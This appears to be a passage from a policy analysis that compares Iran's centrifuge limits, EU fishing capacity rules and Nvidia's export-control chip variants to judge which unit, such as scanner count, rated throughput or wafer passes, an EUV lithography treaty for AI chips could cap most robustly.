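Either limit alone would have left Iran a few months from a bomb's worth of material, while the two together gave about a year. The Arms Control Association also puts the combined effect at a year or more. (The table leaves out the time needed to reconnect the machines for higher enrichment, so real breakout times would be somewhat longer.)

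The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), written during the talks, favoured a tight cap on the number of machines over limits on stock or total SWU. Iran could stay within a stock limit only by continually shipping out or converting new material, so it could start to exceed the limit by claiming a fault at the conversion plant. Iran had also proposed a cap on total SWU, which it would meet by spinning its centrifuges more slowly, but it could quickly speed them up again. To exceed a low cap on machines, it would have to install more of them. The same argument counts against slowing scanners with software, and against capping wafer passes, which allows idle capacity.

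The final text, E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), capped centrifuges by model as well as number. Iran could replace a failed IR-1 only with another IR-1, after inspectors had confirmed the failure, and had to put its surplus machines into monitored storage. It could keep testing small groups of advanced centrifuges, but had to remix the enriched and depleted gas so the tests produced no enriched uranium. An EUV treaty could similarly let chipmakers run research scanners only if inspectors saw the wafers destroyed.

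Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit the main enrichment plant at Natanz every day. They could use electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment while the plant was running. The agreement also called for a common procedure to measure the performance of three centrifuge models. To detect machines built elsewhere, inspectors could count and number every centrifuge rotor tube and bellows and monitor the equipment that made these key parts.

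Iran initially complied. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that it removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and eliminated 98% of its uranium stockpile. The United States announced its withdrawal in May 2018, after which Iran exceeded the limits, and in February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Four years later, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, estimated the capacity of what Iran had installed:

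| Type | Centrifuges | SWU per year | SWU per centrifuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | about 7,200 | 6,500 | 0.9 |
| Advanced models | 13,355 | 52,262 | 3.9 |

Iran had about 6% more centrifuges than before the agreement, but nearly three times the estimated capacity. If the agreement had allowed 5,060 centrifuges of any model, Iran could eventually have more than quadrupled its capacity without exceeding the limit. The gain for EUV would be smaller, because the planned 330-wafer scanner is only about twice as fast as the reference fleet's machines.

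After the extra monitoring stopped, the IAEA said that it had lost track of Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and that it would "not be possible to restore" this knowledge (quoted by Albright and colleagues). Inspectors could still count the centrifuges at Natanz and the underground plant at Fordow, but not any that Iran had made and stored elsewhere. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors stopped all field work during the military attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

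The agreement's limit on centrifuges resembles the rule that a scanner may be replaced only by one of the same speed, and a cap on SWU would have resembled a cap on rated throughput. The limit on enriched uranium stocks has no counterpart among the four EUV units. The nearest equivalent would be a limit on how many AI chips a country may hold, because chips, like enriched uranium, remain useful after the machines have stopped.

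The comparison with Iran is weakest on supply. Iran built its own centrifuges, whereas every chipmaker has to buy its EUV scanners from ASML. Undeclared sites have been the main weakness of nuclear inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest inspection systems, but an earlier system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly missed secret sites. An EUV fab would be harder to hide because its scanners would appear in ASML's records.

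### Fishing boats

Fisheries regulators have used a wider range of units, each of which has a close EUV equivalent:

| Limit on fishing | Closest EUV unit |
|---|---|
| Number of vessels | Scanner count |
| Engine power and tonnage | Rated throughput |
| Days at sea | Exposure hours |
| Catch | Wafer passes |

Limiting the number of vessels does not stop each one from catching more. Researchers call the gradual improvement in boats and equipment "technological creep". ENN's *New technology allows fleets to double fishing capacity and deplete fish stocks* reports on an analysis of more than 50 studies. The analysis found that aids such as GPS and fishfinders raise a boat's capacity to catch fish by an average of 2% a year. Its lead author, Deng Palomares, says in the University of British Columbia's press release that ten boats will have the fishing power of twenty a generation later. A review,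 *Technological development in fisheries management*, puts the growth at 3.2% a year, counting better nets, engines and deck equipment as well as electronics.

At these rates, fishing power per vessel doubles in 22 to 35 years. ASML's plans imply that the rating of its fastest low-NA scanner will rise by 7–9% a year, doubling in eight to ten years. A cap on the number of scanners would therefore weaken much faster than a cap on the number of boats, though a fleet of scanners always lags behind the newest model.

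A modest cut in the number of boats may not offset the creep in fishing power. Fishing licences in the European Union fell by 6% between 2020 and 2024, to 68,085, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). If each vessel's fishing power grew by 2–3.2% a year over those four years, the fleet's total rose by about 2–6% despite the cut. This estimate is rough because it treats all vessels as equal and uses average growth rates that may not fit the EU fleet.

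The EU also caps its fleets' total tonnage and engine power, which should account for bigger and more powerful vessels. But the recorded engine power is often wrong. A 2019 study, which included physical checks on 68 vessels in 14 member states, found misreporting to be a "widespread phenomenon", according to the Irish Examiner's *EU states failing to monitor fishery engine power*.

The campaign group Oceana (2025) reports a more extreme case in the Spanish Mediterranean, where 94% of the vessels it analysed appeared to have more power than their certificates stated. The 50 vessels were certified at a total of 14,393 horsepower, but Oceana put their actual power at 32,980, or 2.3 times as much. Oceana relied on interviews and documents instead of testing the engines, so its total is less reliable than a measurement would be. Still, it is consistent with an investigation by Journalismfund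 Europe, which describes manipulated certification documents and competition among fishers for faster boats since around the 1980s.

Regulators have been slow to correct the problem. The European Commission opened talks with 15 member states and set up a technical working group in 2022. From January 2028, about nine years after the 2019 study, high-risk vessels will have to carry devices that continuously monitor their engine power.

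Under-declared engines also undermine limits on days at sea, since a stronger boat can catch more in a day. For 2025, the Commission proposed cutting the days that Mediterranean trawlers may fish by 79%, the Green European Journal reports, though ministers settled on less. The crew of La Perla de Palamós, a trawler whose engine matches its declared 500 horsepower, would prefer stricter control of engine power. They have a point, because an equal percentage cut in days shortens every boat's season by the same share, but a boat with twice its declared power can still catch twice the intended amount each day. A cap on exposure hours would similarly favour chipmakers with faster scanners, even if they declared the scanners' speed accurately.

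A catch quota avoids the problem of engines and equipment because it limits the fish caught. It works only if somebody counts the whole catch, and crews have reason to throw fish overboard if landing them would use up the quota or bring a poor price. The EU therefore introduced a landing obligation, fully in force since 2019, which requires crews to bring ashore all the fish they catch of regulated species. The Commission's audits and other reports still found extensive illegal discarding in several sea basins. By January 2028, vessels of 18 metres or more with a high risk of breaking the rule will have to carry cameras.

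Quotas are also vulnerable to false records. In 2024, misreporting accounted for almost 80% of the suspected infringements that joint inspections found in the Baltic Sea, and more than 40% in every other area except the Mediterranean. On shore, the Commission found fish weighed on unapproved scales, some catches not fully weighed, and improper deductions from recorded weights. Only eight of 22 member states had fully automated their cross-checks of catch data.

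The history of discards is a reason to count wafers at the EUV scanner, because a count of finished wafers would miss any that the fab exposed and then scrapped or diverted.

An EUV verifier would have a much easier job than a fisheries inspector. In 2024 the EU had 13,490 people authorised to inspect fisheries, for 68,085 licensed vessels, many of them small and working far from shore. EUV scanners number in the hundreds, come from one supplier and stand in a few known buildings, whereas boat engines come from many makers and any competent mechanic can alter one. Poor fisheries data show that a good unit is of little use without reliable counting, but given these differences, they don't show that a cap on wafer passes would fail.

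### Nvidia's A800 and H800

The supplier itself adapted its product to chip export controls. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for sales to China of chips that crossed two thresholds: a computing score of 4,800, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and 600 gigabytes per second of data transfer to and from other chips. AI companies train large models on thousands of chips working together, so slow connections between them can waste much of their computing power.

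A chip needed a licence only if it crossed both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by lowering one number. By early November 2022 it was offering the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections but the same computing score. It did the same with the newer H100, which became the H800. The bandwidths below are for the fast links between chips.

| Chip | Computing score | Link bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence under the 2022 rule | Licence under the October 2023 rule |
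|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | No | No |

Slower links were a handicap, but engineers could work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and, according to its technical report, set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication. Giving up about 15% of the units was tolerable because the chips otherwise had the H100's computing power.

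In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the bandwidth threshold, so a computing score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. The department also added a measure of computing per square millimetre of chip, so that buyers could not get the same result by combining many smaller chips. The A800 and H800 fell under the new rule.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which has only about 15% of the H100's computing score but faster memory. Memory speed largely determines how fast a chip can generate text with a trained model, so the H20 was much more useful for running AI than you would expect from its score. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, this time because of its memory and link bandwidth, but it reversed course that summer.

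These thresholds most resemble limits on rated throughput, since both regulate a machine by its specifications. If an EUV agreement banned scanners rated above 200 wafers per hour, ASML would have a strong incentive to offer one rated at 199. A cap on the summed ratings of all scanners is more robust, because every wafer per hour counts toward the total and there is no per-machine threshold to design around. It would also limit the number of machines, whereas the chip thresholds let a Chinese company buy as many A800s as Nvidia would sell it. The total would still be accurate only if the ratings were honest.

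Like ASML, Nvidia dominates supply of its product and knows it far better than the regulator does. But Nvidia had many customers in China and could adapt an existing chip for them within weeks, while ASML has only a few EUV customers, and inspectors could examine each machine it delivers. The greater difference is that an EUV treaty would be harder to correct. The United States took a year to close the gap in its 2022 rule and could do so alone, whereas changing the unit in a treaty would require the consent of countries whose chipmakers were benefiting from the old unit.
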